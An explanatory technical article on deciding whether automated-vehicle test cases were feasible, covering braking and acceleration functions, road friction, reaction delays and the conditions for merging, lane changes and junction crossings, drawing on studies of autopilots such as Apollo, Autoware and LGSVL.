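# Feasibility of test cases for automated vehicles: checking that a safe control policy exists before assigning blame for a collision

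## Why a collision in a test is not yet a failure

The autopilot of an automated vehicle is the software that drives it without a human at the controls, interpreting sensor data and commanding the brakes, accelerator and steering. Its developers have to show that it can cope with other drivers, pedestrians and traffic signals, so they test it in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads. The global rules that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 require evidence of all three kinds, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Many of the simulated and track tests put the vehicle in danger on purpose, and some end in a collision. A collision counts against the autopilot only if the vehicle could have avoided it. A test case is feasible if there was at least one safe way through it within the vehicle's physical limits. If there was none,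 the collision results from how the tester set up the test and is not evidence of bad driving.

### How a scenario-based test works

*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment with three parts: a test case generator, a simulator and an oracle. The generator produces a test case, which sets the starting position and speed of the vehicle under test and what the other road users and signals will do. The simulator runs in short cycles. In each cycle, the autopilot receives a description of what the vehicle could perceive from its position and computes the vehicle's speed and position for the next fraction of a second, and the simulator then updates the map. The result is a scenario, which is the sequence of states over the whole run. The oracle checks those states against a list of properties (no collision,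 no red light run, no pointless blocking of the road) and gives a pass or fail for each.

Here, a control policy is the path that the vehicle under test takes through the scenario, including its speed at every step. The term also covers paths the vehicle could have taken but did not. In robotics, a policy usually means a rule for choosing actions. The other vehicles and pedestrians are often scripted road users, whose movements the tester sets in advance. For example, a scripted car might pull out of a side street at a set second, whatever happens around it. Terminology varies between papers. Most call the vehicle under test the ego vehicle. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) defines a scenario as a general type of traffic situation, and a test case as a scenario with a starting state and a route.

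Testers search for dangerous situations because these are rare in ordinary driving. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report in about 50 million driverless miles by the robotaxi company Waymo, or one in roughly 780,000 miles. The worst crashes are far rarer. Waymo reports 47 fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over about 220 million miles to March 2026, a reduction of 94%, which implies about three such crashes. This is a good safety record, but it gives an engineer little evidence of how the autopilot behaves when another car cuts in at close range. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*, a review of 86 papers by Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021), starts from the same difficulty, which is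 that no feasible mileage can cover the practically infinite number of situations a vehicle may meet.

So researchers build generators that search for dangerous scenarios. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first search for conflicts, which are hazardous situations that stop short of a crash, and then alter them until a crash occurs. A single run against Apollo, the autopilot of the Chinese company Baidu, produced up to 12 distinct types of collision. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses one language model to write test cases and a second to redirect it whenever the search stalls. About 91% of the resulting scenarios ended in a collision. That rate measures how well the generator produces collisions, and it can be used to judge the autopilot only after someone has separated the collisions that better driving would have prevented from the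 unavoidable ones.

### One obstacle, two sets of brakes

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car that starts a test at high speed with a fixed obstacle close ahead. For example, the car might be travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with the obstacle 40 m ahead in its lane and no room to steer around it. A car that brakes at a constant deceleration a from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2a). With brakes that deliver 8 m/s², the car stops in 400/16 = 25 m, which leaves 15 m to spare. With 4 m/s², as on a wet road or with a heavy load, it needs 400/8 = 50 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s even if its autopilot brakes fully from the first instant.

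The test case is identical in both runs. It is feasible for any car that can brake at 5 m/s² or more and infeasible for the rest, so feasibility depends on both the test case and the vehicle. An oracle that checks only for contact returns "fail" both for the car whose autopilot never used its strong brakes and for the car with weak brakes whose autopilot did everything possible.

### The condition and what it leaves open

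The principle that Li and colleagues draw from the example is that a vehicle is liable for a collision only if a feasible safe policy existed. In symbols, let q₀ be the starting state of the vehicle under test and s the movements of everything else, so that the test case is the pair (q₀, s). Then:

*(q₀, s) is feasible if and only if there exists a control policy p such that p starts from q₀, p stays within the vehicle's limits, and the scenario (p, s) contains no collision and no breach of the traffic rules.*

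*If the vehicle is liable for a collision in (q₀, s), then (q₀, s) is feasible.*

As worded, the second line of the principle makes feasibility necessary for liability but not sufficient. In practice, Li and colleagues treat any violation in a feasible test case as the autopilot's fault. That step needs a separate justification, because "there exists" includes policies that someone could find only with hindsight. For example, if a pedestrian is about to step out from behind a parked van, a policy that slows down in advance exists even if the autopilot had no reason to choose it.

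The condition has no truth value until the tester has settled four matters.

A braking figure was enough for the fixed obstacle, but a complete description of the vehicle's limits must also include acceleration, since some collisions can be avoided only by speeding up to get out of the way. It must also specify whether steering counts. Li and colleagues use three functions for braking and acceleration along the route (the A/D functions), so their candidate policies exclude emergency swerves. Ghazal and colleagues count a collision as avoidable if the vehicle had 5 m of free space to one side.

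When a script fixes the other vehicles' movements in advance, they are the same for every control policy, so the tester can compare policies directly. When the other vehicles respond to the vehicle under test, each policy would produce different traffic, and the tester needs a model of those responses to check whether a safe policy exists. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by considering only cases in which the vehicle under test has to give way. The other vehicles then don't have to react to it, and the tester may fix their movements beforehand as long as they obey the traffic rules.

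Whether a collision counts as avoidable depends on how far back the check starts, because almost any collision can be avoided given enough time and almost none can be avoided a tenth of a second before impact. *Teach-to-Crash* checks the last two seconds. Ghazal and colleagues rate a collision as avoidable if, at any sampled instant in that window, the clear distance ahead exceeded v²/(2a) + 1.5 m, with a set at 6.5 m/s², or if there was 5 m of free space to the side. They describe these values as heuristics they chose themselves. Suppose a car holds 30 m/s towards a fixed obstacle with no room beside it. Two seconds before impact it is 60 m away and needs about 71 m, so the collision is rated unavoidable. Three seconds before impact it was 90 m away, so a window one second longer would have reversed the rating.

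Whether a test case is feasible depends partly on the traffic rules. If a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a solid line into the oncoming lane, it has no safe policy under the definition above, which also requires it to obey traffic rules. Testers who check only for collisions will therefore find more test cases feasible than testers who also enforce the rules.

### False rejection and false acceptance

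An infeasible test case leads the tester to fail a vehicle for a collision it could not have avoided, which Li and colleagues call false rejection in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. Such test cases are easy to produce by accident. A scripted car that cuts in at close range and brakes hard will cause a crash with almost any autopilot, and a search program scored on collisions is rewarded for finding that manoeuvre.

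Some testers guard against false rejection by excluding whole types of crash. *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that invents new test cases from crash records. The instructions forbid cases in which another vehicle hits the vehicle under test from behind or meets it head-on. Such a filter is easy to apply and removes many unfair cases, but it is only loosely connected to feasibility. A car that brakes for no reason on a motorway may well be to blame when another vehicle hits it from behind, yet the filter excludes that case. It also allows cut-ins that leave the vehicle under test no room to stop.

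False acceptance is the opposite error: the vehicle passes a test that demanded nothing of it. Li and colleagues show how often this can happen with a merge. The vehicle under test approaches a main road, at distance x_e from the merge point and speed v_e. An arriving vehicle with priority is on the main road, at distance x_a, and keeps a constant speed v_a. The two collide if both are within a distance d of the merge point at the same time. Now suppose that the autopilot ignores the other vehicle altogether and holds its speed. It occupies the danger zone from time (x_e − d)/v_e to time (x_e + d)/v_e, the arriving vehicle occupies it from (x_a − d)/v_a to (x_a + d)/v_a, and the two intervals overlap only if

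|x_e/v_e − x_a/v_a| ≤ d/v_e + d/v_a.

At equal speeds this reduces to |x_e − x_a| ≤ 2d. With d = 5 m, the vehicles miss each other whenever their starting distances differ by more than 10 m. If a tester drew both distances at random between 0 and 200 m, an autopilot that ignores traffic on the main road would pass about nine times in ten.

A green light that the car can reach and clear at its present speed is also a poor test, because careful and reckless autopilots both pass it. Li and colleagues class such scenarios as irrelevant and want test cases in which a vehicle that keeps its initial speed fails. The feasibility condition does not exclude these scenarios, since even an empty road satisfies it. A test therefore needs a scenario in which some policy succeeds but keeping the initial speed does not. Even then, an autopilot that stops and waits at every junction, with no other vehicle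 in sight, could still pass. It would avoid collisions but be useless in traffic, so the oracle should check progress as well as collisions.

### Nominal conditions and the hardest fair test

Feasibility also depends on what the tester may assume about the world. Li and colleagues tie it to nominal operating conditions, which are those the developers designed the vehicle for. In these conditions, the brakes, tyres and steering work and carry out the autopilot's commands correctly, and no attacker interferes. The road has no temporary roadworks, and its markings and signs make clear who has priority. Other road users obey the law. On this view, if a driver runs a stop sign and hits the side of the vehicle under test, the collision is outside nominal conditions and does not count as a failure of the autopilot.

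The assumption that other road users obey the rules is the most open to challenge, since human drivers break rules every day and passengers expect their vehicle to cope with some of it. Zhang and colleagues argue that an automated vehicle should tolerate a certain level of misbehaviour by others, and that failing to survive tolerable misbehaviour is a defect in the vehicle. They concede that the boundary is vague, because they know of no method that completely defines a vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is meant to work. A tester who assumes perfect obedience gets clear verdicts, but for traffic that is somewhat more orderly than real traffic.

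The meaning of "nominal" varies between sources. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets separate requirements for nominal, critical and failure scenarios, and counts emergencies as critical. For Li and colleagues, a test can be both nominal and critical when the emergency is severe but everyone else is driving legally and the vehicle is in working order.

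Testers want a test that is difficult but still has a safe policy, and this is hard to achieve. An easy test reveals little, and each increase in difficulty brings the test closer to the point where no safe policy exists. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) order test cases by difficulty on this basis, calling one more critical than another if the existence of a safe policy in the first implies that one exists in the second. The fixed-obstacle example shows what happens as the distance shrinks for a car that is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s².

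| Distance to obstacle | Braking needed if it starts at once | Longest delay before full braking |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 2.5 m/s² | 2.75 s |
| 40 m | 5 m/s² | 0.75 s |
| 25 m | 8 m/s² | none |
| 20 m | 10 m/s² | infeasible |

At 25 m, the only policy that avoids a collision is full braking from the first instant, so this is the hardest fair test. But if the brakes deliver 7 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the car needs nearly 29 m to stop, which makes the test impossible, and the tester will record a false rejection. Real autopilots also need time to perceive and react, so a fair test of the whole system must allow more distance than the brakes alone require.

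Infeasible tests are still useful. In their study of end-to-end autopilots, Li and colleagues distinguish "accidental" test cases, which deliberately create abnormal situations to find out how far an autopilot can reduce the risk. The car with weak brakes hits the obstacle at 9 m/s if its autopilot responds well and at 20 m/s if it does not respond at all, a large difference for anyone inside. A tester can fairly grade the autopilot on the speed of that impact, but not on whether it hits the obstacle.

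Researchers decide whether a collision was avoidable in three main ways. Li and colleagues calculate it from the vehicle's limits, as in the stopping-distance example but with other traffic added. Others compare the vehicle with a reference driver, which is a computer model with a fixed reaction time and fixed braking; *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), for example, plots where several such models would have stopped the car. A third approach is to search by computer for a manoeuvre that would have avoided the collision. If the search finds one, the test case is feasible, provided that the model of the vehicle is right, but if it finds none, it may have missed one.

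## Measuring how hard the vehicle can brake and accelerate

To calculate whether a vehicle could have avoided a collision, a tester first needs to know its limits. A detailed engineering model would cover the motor, brakes, tyres and suspension. In their 2024 study, Li and colleagues avoid building one by using the three A/D functions (for acceleration and deceleration):

- *B(v)*, the braking distance: how many metres the vehicle needs to stop from speed v, in metres per second.
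- *AT(v, x)*, the acceleration time: how many seconds it takes to cover x metres while accelerating from speed v.
- *AV(v, x)*, the acceleration speed: how fast it is going, in metres per second, at the end of those x metres.

The first function shows whether the vehicle can stop before a junction. The other two show whether it can get through ahead of another vehicle and how fast it will be going when it leaves, which matters if there is a queue on the far side.

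### Two properties and the simplest case

Li and colleagues require the functions to be strict and monotonic. Strictness means that B(0) = 0, AT(v, 0) = 0 and AV(v, 0) = v. In other words, a stationary car needs no distance to stop, and a car that has covered no distance has used no time and gained no speed. Monotonicity means that a higher speed never shortens the braking distance, and that accelerating over a longer distance never takes less time or ends at a lower speed. A car that starts at a higher speed must also finish at least as fast over the same distance. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* adds the requirement that a higher starting speed must not lengthen the time needed to cover a given distance. One of the autopilots that Li and colleagues tested violates these requirements.

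The functions are easy to derive if the rates are constant. For braking at b m/s², B(v) is the v²/(2b) of the fixed-obstacle example. A car that accelerates at a m/s² covers x = vt + at²/2 metres in t seconds. Solving for t gives

AT(v, x) = (√(v² + 2ax) − v)/a and AV(v, x) = √(v² + 2ax).

For example, a car that starts at 10 m/s and accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 30 m in 2.4 seconds and ends at 14.8 m/s.

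### When braking builds up gradually

A car cannot reach full braking instantly, and most autopilots deliberately increase braking slowly for passenger comfort. The rate at which acceleration changes is called jerk and is measured in m/s³. Baidu's autopilot, Apollo 8.0, keeps jerk between −4 and 2 m/s³, acceleration below 2 m/s² and deceleration below 6 m/s². When it brakes, deceleration rises linearly from zero to its maximum, stays there if the speed is high enough, and then falls linearly back to zero.

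Li and colleagues obtain B(v) from such a profile by integrating twice. Let b(t) be the deceleration t seconds after braking begins. The car stops at the time T when it has lost all its speed:

∫₀ᵀ b(t) dt = v.

The braking distance is its speed added up over that time:

B(v) = ∫₀ᵀ [v − ∫₀^τ b(t) dt] dτ.

For acceleration at a rate a(t), the first step is to find the time T at which the car has covered x metres:

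∫₀ᵀ [v + ∫₀^τ a(t) dt] dτ = x.

That T is AT(v, x), and AV(v, x) is v + ∫₀ᵀ a(t) dt.

For example, a car brakes from 20 m/s to a stop, with deceleration that builds up at 4 m/s³ to a maximum of 6 m/s² and eases off at 2 m/s³. The build-up lasts 1.5 seconds, during which the car travels 27.75 m and slows only to 15.5 m/s. It then brakes at the full 6 m/s² for 1.08 seconds and 13.3 m, which slows it to 9 m/s. The easing-off takes the last 3 seconds and 9 m. The car travels 50.0 m in total, the figure that Li and colleagues publish, and covers more than half of that distance before it reaches full braking.

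| Speed | Apollo's braking distance | Distance at a constant 6 m/s² | Constant rate that would match Apollo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 6.1 m | 2.1 m | 2.0 m/s² |
| 10 m/s | 17.3 m | 8.3 m | 2.9 m/s² |
| 15 m/s | 31.7 m | 18.8 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 50.0 m | 33.3 m | 4.0 m/s² |

A tester who read only the headline limit of 6 m/s² would therefore put the braking distance from 20 m/s at 33 m, and would fail Apollo for hitting an obstacle 40 m away that it could not have avoided within its own settings. At 13.5 m/s and above, the integrals reduce to

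B(v) = v²/12 + 0.75v + 1.7.

The first term is the stopping distance at a constant 6 m/s². The second is the distance the car covers in 0.75 seconds, so building up and releasing the braking gradually adds about as much stopping distance as a driver reacting 0.75 seconds late.

The effect on acceleration is smaller. From 10 m/s, Apollo covers 30 m in 2.6 seconds and ends at 13.6 m/s. A car that accelerates at a constant 2 m/s² covers the same distance in 2.4 seconds and ends at 14.8 m/s.

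### Measuring the functions by experiment

The autopilot in Carla, an open-source driving simulator, has no explicit formula for its braking and acceleration rates, so Li and colleagues measured them. To find B(v), they started the car at speed v with an obstacle ahead and ran the simulation until the car stopped or hit it. They began with the obstacle at distance zero and moved it farther away step by step. B(v) is the first distance at which the car stopped in time.

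To measure acceleration, Li and colleagues put the car on a clear road at speed v with a higher speed limit v′, and recorded how long it took to reach v′ and how far it travelled. They then raised v′ until that distance equalled the distance of interest, x. The time recorded in the final run is AT(v, x), and the final speed limit is AV(v, x). They used a simpler method in their later study of end-to-end autopilots, in which a neural network turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into driving commands. They let the car accelerate on a clear road and recorded its time and speed after x metres.

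The measured values for the end-to-end autopilots cover only low speeds because these autopilots never drive fast. On an empty road, LMDrive and MILE reached 6.5 m/s, InterFuser 5 m/s and Transfuser 4 m/s. Li and colleagues warn that such low top speeds can hide faults that appear only at higher speeds. InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive have identical functions because they use the same kind of controller, with the same settings, to turn planned paths into braking and acceleration. They need 1.9 m to stop from 4 m/s and 2.3 m from 5 m/s. MILE's network outputs the braking command directly, and the car needs 2.4 m to stop from either speed. This barely satisfies monotonicity, but it is odd for a car and suggests that the network brakes harder from 5 m/s than from 4 m/s.

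The obstacle method has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that a car which stops for an obstacle at 12 m would also stop for one at 13 m, which isn't guaranteed when a neural network controls the car. If the autopilot happens to brake well at 12 m and badly at 13 m, using the first success gives too short a braking distance. Second, the results can vary between runs. Li and colleagues found that Carla can produce different sensor data from the same simulated state, so they ran each test case for the end-to-end autopilots five times. Braking distance also needs to be measured repeatedly, and a cautious tester would use the distance at which the car stops every time.

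The measured B(v) also includes any delay in detecting the obstacle, because an end-to-end autopilot has to detect it in camera or lidar data before it can brake. A B(v) calculated from Apollo's published settings does not include this delay.

### Why speed and distance may not be enough

Suppose a car is braking from 20 m/s and its speed has fallen to 15 m/s. It seems natural that the distance it still needs should be B(15), the same as for any other car at that speed. If so, the braking function is additive. With **B**(v, v′) for the distance needed to slow from v to v′,

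B(v) = **B**(v, v′) + B(v′).

Braking distances are additive when a car brakes at a constant rate b. The distance needed to slow from v to v′ plus the distance needed to stop from v′ equals the distance needed to stop from v: (v² − v′²)/(2b) + v′²/(2b) = v²/(2b). Apollo's braking distances don't add up this way. By Li and colleagues' figures, an Apollo car stopping from 20 m/s needs another 20.4 m once it has slowed to 15 m/s. A car that has been driving steadily at 15 m/s needs 31.7 m to stop, because it still has to build up to full braking, while the first car is already there. Three of the four autopilots in the 2024 study behave this way.

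| Autopilot | New stop from 15 m/s | Distance left at 15 m/s in a stop from 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 31.7 m | 20.4 m |
| Autoware | 29.8 m | 23.6 m |
| Carla | 15.8 m | 13.8 m |
| LGSVL | 3.8 m | 3.8 m |

The gap can be larger at motorway speeds. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li and colleagues compare the distance needed for a new stop from 27.5 m/s with the distance left in a stop from 30 m/s once the vehicle has slowed to 27.5 m/s. The distances differ by 26.0 m for Apollo and 22.1 m for Autoware, another open-source autopilot. Of the eight autopilots in the paper, only LGSVL, which is built into the simulator of the same name, brakes additively.

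Speed and distance alone are therefore not enough to judge whether a test case is feasible. Suppose an obstacle appears 25 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, under Apollo's limits. If the car is already braking fully, it stops with about 4 m to spare. If it is holding its speed, it needs 31.7 m to stop and hits the obstacle. If it is accelerating at 2 m/s², it takes half a second to bring its acceleration down to zero, gaining a little speed, and needs about 41 m in all. The test case is feasible only in the first of these situations.

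A tester can avoid the problem at the start of a test by having the vehicle under test begin at a steady speed, so that B(v) applies unchanged. The problem returns when someone stops a recording halfway and asks whether the car could still avoid a collision. Applying B(15) to the car that is already braking would give the answer "no", even though the car goes on to stop safely. The two-second check by Ghazal and colleagues avoids this contradiction, but only by assuming that every car brakes fully, at a constant 6.5 m/s², from the first instant.

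A better remedy is to include the current acceleration in the vehicle's state, alongside its position and speed. Two cars with the same speed and deceleration then need the same distance to stop, regardless of how they began braking, and the tester can run the integrals from that point. The tester has to keep track of more data, including the acceleration at each moment, which a simulator can record.

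Acceleration has the same defect. Apollo goes from 10 to 12.1 m/s in a single 20 m burst. In a 10 m burst it reaches only 10.6 m/s, and a second would bring it to about 11.2 m/s, because acceleration has to build up from zero and ease off again in each burst. A driver who hesitates halfway across a junction and then sets off again therefore needs more time than AT gives for the whole distance. Passing a test from 20 m/s also does not show that an autopilot would pass from 15 m/s, which is part of the wider question of whether autopilots behave consistently.

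### Whose limits count

Li and colleagues introduce the A/D functions to describe how the vehicle itself responds when the autopilot commands it to brake or accelerate. In practice, they take the numbers from the autopilot's settings or behaviour, which can differ widely from what the vehicle can do. The car with good brakes in the earlier example could decelerate at 8 m/s² and stop from 20 m/s in 25 m. With Apollo driving, the same car would need 50 m. A collision with an obstacle 40 m away would therefore be avoidable given the car's brakes, but unavoidable under Apollo's settings.

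One reason to respect the gentler limits is that hard braking can injure passengers and surprise the driver behind, so a developer may reasonably restrict it. The limits also suit Li and colleagues' aim of finding out whether an autopilot judges its own abilities correctly. An autopilot makes a mistake if it pulls out in front of traffic when its limits prevent it from accelerating hard enough to complete the manoeuvre, even if the motor is capable of more.

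The objection is that this lets the developer set the standard. Suppose a developer capped braking at a constant 2 m/s². The braking distance from 20 m/s would be 100 m, and the feasibility check would excuse every collision with an obstacle that started closer than that. Weaker braking would therefore reduce the number of tests the autopilot could fail. If the tester has measured B(v) with the obstacle method, the argument is circular, because B(v) is by definition the distance at which this autopilot stops in time. A test that places an obstacle at that distance can hardly reveal that the autopilot brakes too late. It can reveal inconsistency or a poor decision about whether to stop or go, but not poor braking.

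The same applies to acceleration. Autoware limits its acceleration to 1 m/s² and takes 5.0 seconds to cover its first 10 m from a standstill, whereas Apollo takes 3.7. On a main road with a speed limit of 80 km/h, an approaching car travels 29 m in the extra 1.3 seconds. A gap that Apollo could use may be infeasible for Autoware, so the two autopilots face different tests even at the same junction, which makes their failure rates hard to compare. A tester who wants to rank autopilots needs common limits for all of them. Someone has to choose those limits, just as someone has to choose the braking rates used in responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formulas for safe distances.

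LGSVL has the opposite fault, because its car brakes and accelerates too hard. The car's deceleration is four times its current speed (dv/dt = −4v), so it loses 4 m/s with every metre it travels, and B(v) is v/4. It stops from 20 m/s (72 km/h) in 5 m. Its average deceleration over that distance is 40 m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity, and its initial deceleration is twice that. From a standstill, it reaches 16.6 m/s in 1.1 seconds. Li and colleagues call these functions unrealistic. Under them, a test case with an obstacle 6 m in front of a car at 72 km/h is feasible, but passing it doesn't show how an autopilot would behave on a road.

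LGSVL is also the autopilot that violates monotonicity, because starting faster can leave it slower after 10 m. It reaches 16.6 m/s over that distance from a standstill, but only 16.5 m/s if it starts at 5 m/s. Its acceleration rule includes a factor that grows with the time since the car began to accelerate, and a car starting from a standstill takes longer to cover the 10 m.

It is therefore safest to calculate the braking distance twice, once using the car's physical limits and once using the limits set in the autopilot. For the car above at 20 m/s, no autopilot could avoid an obstacle closer than 25 m. If the car hits an obstacle that was more than 50 m away, Apollo failed even though its settings allowed it to stop. Between 25 and 50 m, the car could have stopped if its settings had allowed harder braking, so the collision counts against the choice of settings. A developer may be able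 to defend that choice for ordinary driving, but it is harder to defend in an emergency. If the autopilot has a separate emergency mode with stronger braking, the tester should use the limits of that mode.

### Roads, slopes and delays

The limits of the machine depend in turn on the road. Tyres can push against the road with a force of at most μ times the weight they carry, where μ is the coefficient of friction. On a slope of angle θ, the greatest possible deceleration is

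b = g(μ cos θ + sin θ) uphill and b = g(μ cos θ − sin θ) downhill,

with g = 9.81 m/s². The mass of the car cancels out, so a heavy load does not lengthen the stop as long as the tyres set the limit. If the brakes reach their greatest force F before the tyres slip, the deceleration on the level is F/m, and each extra kilogram makes the stop longer.

Delays add distance before the deceleration begins. During a delay of d seconds for sensing and computing, the car travels a further vd metres. If the brakes then build up evenly over r seconds, they add almost vr/2. On a level road, the braking distance is approximately

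B(v) ≈ v²/(2μg) + v(d + r/2).

As an example, we assume a car is travelling at 20 m/s on a wet road. We also assume a friction coefficient of 0.8 in the dry and 0.5 in the wet, a delay of 0.3 seconds for sensing and computing, and 0.4 seconds for the braking force to build up.

| Conditions | Distance needed to stop from 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| Dry and level, full braking at once | 25.5 m |
| Wet and level, full braking at once | 40.8 m |
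| With 0.3 s for sensing and computing | 46.8 m |
| With 0.4 s for brake build-up as well | 50.7 m |
| The same on a 5% downhill slope | 55.3 m |

If an obstacle is 45 m ahead on the level wet road, the car cannot stop in time. It needs 50.7 m, including the delays, and hits the obstacle at about 7.5 m/s even if its autopilot does everything right. A tester who corrects for the wet surface but forgets the delays would calculate a stopping distance of 40.8 m and wrongly declare the test case feasible. On the dry road, the car would stop in about 35 m.

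The 50.0 m in Apollo's table of braking distances does not apply on the wet road, because it assumes a peak deceleration of 6 m/s², which requires friction of at least 0.61 on level ground. If the car kept the same gradual build-up and release but peaked at the 4.9 m/s² that the wet road allows, it would need about 54 m. Rain therefore adds only 4 m to Apollo's gentle stop but 15 m to the shortest stop the tyres allow, which narrows the range of distances in which the autopilot's settings are to blame.

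The tester sets the friction in a simulation but has to estimate it on a test track. Errors in the estimate have a large effect because the braking distance at full deceleration is inversely proportional to μ. In the example, a true value between 0.4 and 0.6 would give a braking distance between 51 and 34 m. A tester who wants to blame the autopilot for a collision should check that it was avoidable at the lowest plausible friction, and one who wants to conclude that nothing could have prevented it should check that it was unavoidable at the highest. If the collision was avoidable at the highest friction but not at the lowest, the test supports neither conclusion.

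Friction, slope and brake build-up are the same for any autopilot that drives the car, but the delay for sensing and computing depends partly on the autopilot. This delay therefore raises the same problem as self-imposed braking limits. If the tester enters the autopilot's actual delay, the check treats collisions caused by slow software as unavoidable. Entering zero assumes a reaction that no system can achieve. The solution is to fix an allowance in advance and apply it to every autopilot. This allowance can't be derived from the vehicle's mechanics, so someone has to decide how quickly a competent driver, human or automated, ought to react.

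## Deciding from those limits whether a safe policy exists

Once testers have the braking and acceleration functions, they can check for a safe policy by comparing a few distances. Li and colleagues (2024) work out these comparisons for four manoeuvres: merging onto a main road, changing lanes, crossing a main road at a yield sign and crossing at a traffic light. In the first three, the vehicle under test has to give way to another vehicle, and in the fourth it has to obey the light. The vehicle has two policies available, stopping before the conflict or going through in time, and the test case is feasible if at least one of them is safe.

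### Three distances and two policies

Where two routes merge, they meet at a single point. Where they cross, they share a stretch of road, the critical zone, which two vehicles must not occupy at the same time. In the 2024 experiments, the zone covers 24 m of the route of the vehicle under test. Three distances describe the start of a test case:

- *x_e*, from the vehicle under test to the merge point or the near edge of the critical zone.
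- *x_a*, from the arriving vehicle, which has priority, to the same conflict along its own route.
- *x_f*, from the merge point or the far edge of the zone to the front vehicle, which is the next one ahead on the route of the vehicle under test.

Caution means stopping before the conflict. From speed v_e, this is possible if

B(v_e) ≤ x_e.

With Apollo's braking settings, a car travelling at 10 m/s can choose caution if it is at least 17.3 m away.

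Progress means accelerating through the conflict ahead of the arriving vehicle. The vehicle under test must get there early enough and then be going slowly enough to stop behind the front vehicle. Harder acceleration makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder. Li and colleagues conservatively assume that the arriving vehicle drives at its road's speed limit, V, and that the front vehicle is stationary.

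### The conditions for progress

In a merge, the vehicle under test reaches the merge point after AT(v_e, x_e) seconds. The arriving vehicle covers V·AT(v_e, x_e) metres in that time. It then has a slower car in its lane and may have to stop, for which it needs another B(V) metres. The first condition is therefore

V·AT(v_e, x_e) + B(V) ≤ x_a.

The vehicle under test passes the merge point at speed AV(v_e, x_e) and must still be able to stop behind the front vehicle:

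B(AV(v_e, x_e)) ≤ x_f.

The critical values are the smallest x_a and x_f that satisfy these conditions. For example, suppose Apollo approaches the merge point at 10 m/s from 17.3 m away, and the main road has a speed limit of 80 km/h (22.2 m/s).

1. Apollo covers the 17.3 m in about 1.6 seconds and is then travelling at 11.7 m/s.
2. In 1.6 seconds, the arriving vehicle covers 22.2 × 1.6 = 35.6 m.
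3. It needs B(22.2) = 59.5 m to stop, so the critical value of x_a is 35.6 + 59.5 = 95.1 m.
4. Apollo needs B(11.7) = 21.8 m to stop behind the front vehicle, which is the critical value of x_f.

The arriving vehicle's braking distance of 59.5 m comes from Apollo's function, which applies only if Apollo, or something that brakes like it, drives that vehicle too. If the vehicle braked at a constant 6 m/s², it would stop in 41 m, and the critical value of x_a would fall to 77 m. If both vehicles take half a second to react, caution requires 22.3 m instead of 17.3 m, and the critical value rises to about 108 m.

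When changing lanes, the vehicle under test holds its speed, so it reaches the other lane after x_e/v_e seconds. Here x_e is the distance it travels while moving across, which Li and colleagues set at 13.5 m. The conditions are

V·x_e/v_e + B(V) ≤ x_a and B(v_e) ≤ x_f.

Caution now means staying in lane and being able to stop behind the vehicle ahead. A slower car needs a larger gap because it takes longer to move across. Under Apollo's limits, the critical value of x_a is 119.6 m at 5 m/s and 89.6 m at 10 m/s.

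At a yield-sign crossing, the vehicle under test has to travel x_e plus the length of the critical zone, c, before the arriving vehicle enters the zone:

V·AT(v_e, x_e + c) ≤ x_a and B(AV(v_e, x_e + c)) ≤ x_f.

The formula has no braking term B(V) because the routes separate again after the zone. It treats both vehicles as points, and at the critical value the arriving vehicle enters the zone just as the other leaves. But a 4.5 m car leaving at 15 m/s takes another 0.3 seconds to clear the zone, and the arriving vehicle covers almost 7 m in that time. A tester can allow for this by adding the car's length to c.

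At a traffic light, the time limit comes from the signal. The light may turn yellow just after the vehicle has decided to go, so it must enter the zone before the yellow phase ends. It must also leave before cross traffic gets a green light, which happens only after a short phase in which all lights are red. With t_y for the length of the yellow phase and t_r for the all-red phase, the conditions are

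AT(v_e, x_e) ≤ t_y, AT(v_e, x_e + c) ≤ t_y + t_r and B(AV(v_e, x_e + c)) ≤ x_f.

In the experiments, the yellow phase lasts three seconds and the all-red phase lasts two. Apollo needs 5.4 seconds to cover 24 m from a standstill at the line, so it cannot clear the junction in time and has to wait.

The table gives the results for Apollo at 10 m/s, with a limit of 80 km/h for the arriving vehicle.

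| Manoeuvre | Time needed | Critical x_a | Critical x_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge from 17.3 m | 1.6 s | 95.1 m | 21.8 m |
| Lane change over 13.5 m | 1.35 s | 89.6 m | 17.3 m |
| Yield-sign crossing from 17.3 m, 24 m zone | 3.3 s | 74 m | 32 m |
| Traffic light, same distances | 1.6 s to enter, 3.3 s to leave | does not apply | 32 m |

Critical values do not separate feasible test cases from infeasible ones. In their experiments, Li and colleagues start the vehicle at x_e = B(v_e), the last point from which it can still stop, so caution is always available and the test case is feasible whatever x_a and x_f are. Suppose Apollo starts the merge above with the arriving vehicle only 60 m away and drives into its side. Apollo could not count on getting through safely, but it could have stopped, so the collision counts against it.

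The critical values determine feasibility only when the vehicle starts too close to the merge point to stop before it. If Apollo starts 12 m from the merge point at 10 m/s, caution is impossible. Progress then takes about 1.2 seconds, and the critical values are 85.2 m for the arriving vehicle and 19.6 m for the front vehicle.

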